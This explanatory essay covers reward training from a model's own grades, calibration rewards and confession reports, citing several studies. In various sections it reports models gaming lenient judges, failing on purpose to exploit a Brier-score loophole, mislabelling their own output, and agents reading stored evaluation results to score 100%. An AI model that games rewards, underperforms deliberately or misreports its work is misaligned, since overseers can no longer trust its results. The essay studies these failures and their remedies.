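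Training a model on its own grades can work nearly as well as training it on a stronger judge's. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters wrote criteria for each part of a task and applied them to its own work. After training on these grades, it succeeded on 72.26% of tasks, compared with 73.10% when a much larger outside model, Kimi, graded the work. Also training the small model to write criteria that agreed with verified outcomes helped more than using Kimi as the judge, raising success to 74.84%. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which adds written critiques to numerical rewards, reports a 4.5% improvement in average accuracy when the model writes the critiques itself.

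### How accepted mistakes spread

Rewarding a model for answers it accepts can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of samples and accepts those answers when grading itself. In another 30% it gives a wrong answer that it accepts, and in the last 30% a wrong answer that it rejects. If each round of training triples the weight of accepted answers, the weights after one round are 120, 90 and 30. Correct answers rise to 50% of samples, but accepted wrong answers also rise, to 37.5%, while rejected wrong answers fall to 12.5%.

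The accepted mistake has grown by the same factor as the right answer because both earned the same reward. Further training can remove the rejected answers, but the ratio of the right answer to the accepted mistake stays at 40 to 30. Accuracy therefore levels off at 57%, while the share of its own answers that the model accepts approaches 100%.

Now suppose the judge rates the mistake slightly higher than the right answer, so each round multiplies the mistake's weight by 4 instead of 3.

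| Rounds of training | Right, equal grades | Accepted mistake, equal grades | Right, mistake graded higher | Accepted mistake, graded higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 55% | 41% | 41% | 55% |
| 3 | 56% | 42% | 36% | 63% |

In the second case, accuracy rises at first because the rejected answers disappear, then falls as the mistake displaces the right answer, while the self-assigned grade rises throughout.

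The judge may also change, since it shares the writer's weights. An update that makes a mistake more common in the model's writing could also make the model grade that mistake more leniently, because it is more familiar. Answers that once received equal grades could then receive unequal ones. Across many questions, as with majority votes, the damage depends on whether the errors push the weights in the same direction. For example, a judge's tendency to favor confident wording could affect its grades on every question.

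### Grades that rise with and without accuracy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found both a rise and a fall in accuracy. They used a version of Qwen3 4B that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The model solved GSM8K problems, then read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" Its reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on the known correct answers.

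When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, containing empty assurances that the answer was correct or repeating the answer endlessly. The decline probably didn't depend on the judge changing during training, because accuracy also began to fall under two judges from other model families whose weights stayed fixed.

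In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 4B answer GSM8K problems in a format that left it little room to reason, judge its own answers, and train on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

How far a model can overrate itself depends on how often it is wrong. With $p$ for its accuracy, $t$ for the share of right answers it accepts and $f$ for its false positive rate, the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy is

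$$(1-p)f - p(1-t) \leq 1-p.$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can overrate its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 84% of the time can overrate it by at most 16. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy started at 84%, and after training it overrated itself by 9 points.

Even a gold reward raised accuracy by only 3 points in the same set-up, so the flat accuracy is limited evidence against self-grading. But the gold reward did not inflate the judge's acceptance rate, which is good evidence that training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. On a sample of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers after training, up from 65%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

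When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, grades rose but accuracy did not in three of five runs. The other two runs showed no grade inflation.

The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers even when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems.

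This judge could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the writer solved in its restricted format. The remedy may help much less when the judge and writer fail on the same questions, as Jin and colleagues' models did with medical images. In Zhou's tests on code, answering first made a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

### Paying for honest confidence

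Training can also grade the self-assessment against the truth. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and receives a reward of $-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This squared-error rule is called the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

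Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is highest when $c = p$, so for any given answer the model scores best on average by stating its actual probability of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, and 0.33 if it is 90%.

The second term creates a loophole, because $p(1-p)$ is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. A model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this happens in practice. Qwen 2.5 3B got almost every question wrong after training on the Brier score alone.

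Adding a reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough. With a reward of $Y - k(c-Y)^2$, an honest model expects

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k=1$ this is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so a better answer always gets a higher reward. With $k=2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On a question it would probably get wrong, the model therefore gets a higher reward by failing on purpose, which gives it 0.

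Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on questions about several source texts, some of which they had removed. The table gives Qwen's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

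With $k=2$, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The same reward brought accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems and barely changed it on another, so a model won't necessarily learn to use a loophole. Mehul Damani and colleagues had earlier proposed the $k=1$ version and proved that it rewards both accuracy and honest confidence.

More accurate confidence after such training does not by itself show that the model has privileged access, since it can also base its confidence on how hard a question looks.

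### Proofs that come with a self-assessment

A proof has no short reference answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore began by having mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to predict the scores. They also trained it to report only flaws that were really there. The proof writer started from the verifier's weights and had to add an assessment of its own proof. Leaving aside a condition on format, its reward was

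$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score, and $m$ is the verifier's mark for the written assessment.

If the proof is worthless and $m$ is 1, the writer gets a reward of 0.24 for calling it worthless and 0 for calling it perfect. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so failing on purpose lowers the reward. Without this training, the writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, much like the models that were lenient towards code when it appeared in their own turn.

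The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, with mathematicians grading its proofs. The best human score was 90. Search contributed a lot to this result. The model started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and then refined the best, so the score does not isolate the effect of rewarding honest self-assessment.

Human labels became less necessary as training went on. In the last two rounds, the researchers labelled new proofs automatically by collecting many verifier reports and keeping a reported flaw only if further checks confirmed it. These labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but the verifier had learned its standards from experts.

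### Confessions

A model may have better evidence about whether it took a shortcut than about whether its answer is true. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties. Another model grades the report only for honesty, and that grade never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a lapse does not reduce that reward.

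In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, it wrote that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It still labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)", then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is based on all cases, including any in which the model followed its instructions. If it had broken an instruction in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of that half.

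OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the grader, so the apparent accuracy of its answers rose while their true accuracy fell. The grader for its confessions was just as easy to fool, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that would convince a judge.

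That explanation fits deliberate shortcuts better than honest mistakes. When confessions failed, it was mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own mistake.

Confessions also worked when the model had answered without written reasoning, so they do not depend entirely on rereading a record of the shortcut. But an outside judge can also count the words in a sentence, so only a cross-model control could show privileged access.

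### Which outside checks help

A judge from another family is less useful as a source of rewards than as a checker of finished answers, because training reinforces any wrong answers that the judge accepts. When Zhou trained Qwen on a Llama model's verdicts, the judge's acceptance rate ended 40 percentage points above the true accuracy. Requiring three judges from different families to agree did not solve the problem. During training, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, and accuracy still collapsed.

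Showing the judge a few correct answers helped more. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it stayed stable.

Some models can learn from a small labelled sample without any self-grading. When Rahman and colleagues trained a small, maths-specialised Qwen model on eight maths problems with gold rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points. Training on 2,048 problems had produced about the same gain at that stage. A Llama model gained only 10.8 points from eight problems and generally needed at least 512 for lasting progress.

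Tuning a judge on a small sample is riskier. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, the judge matched only 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, it matched the human labels on about 41% of the other 39.

Developers can check a model's verdict on code by running the code. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each problem and choose the one it rated best. Compared with taking one at random, this raised the pass rate on hidden tests only from 27% to 29%, but it widened the gap between the model's approval and that pass rate from 20 points to 59.

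Tests can also serve as the reward, as they do in Kimi K2's training on code, but the model must not be able to access the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with file access found stored results from earlier evaluations. Runs that used them scored 100%, while clean runs scored 35.3% to 88.9%.

In mathematics, a formal proof checker can do a similar job by testing whether each step follows from fixed rules. But it needs proofs in a formal language, and DeepSeekMath-V2 writes in ordinary prose, so Shao and colleagues relied on expert scores instead. A checker's approval is also useful only if the formal statement matches the intended problem, which someone still has to verify.
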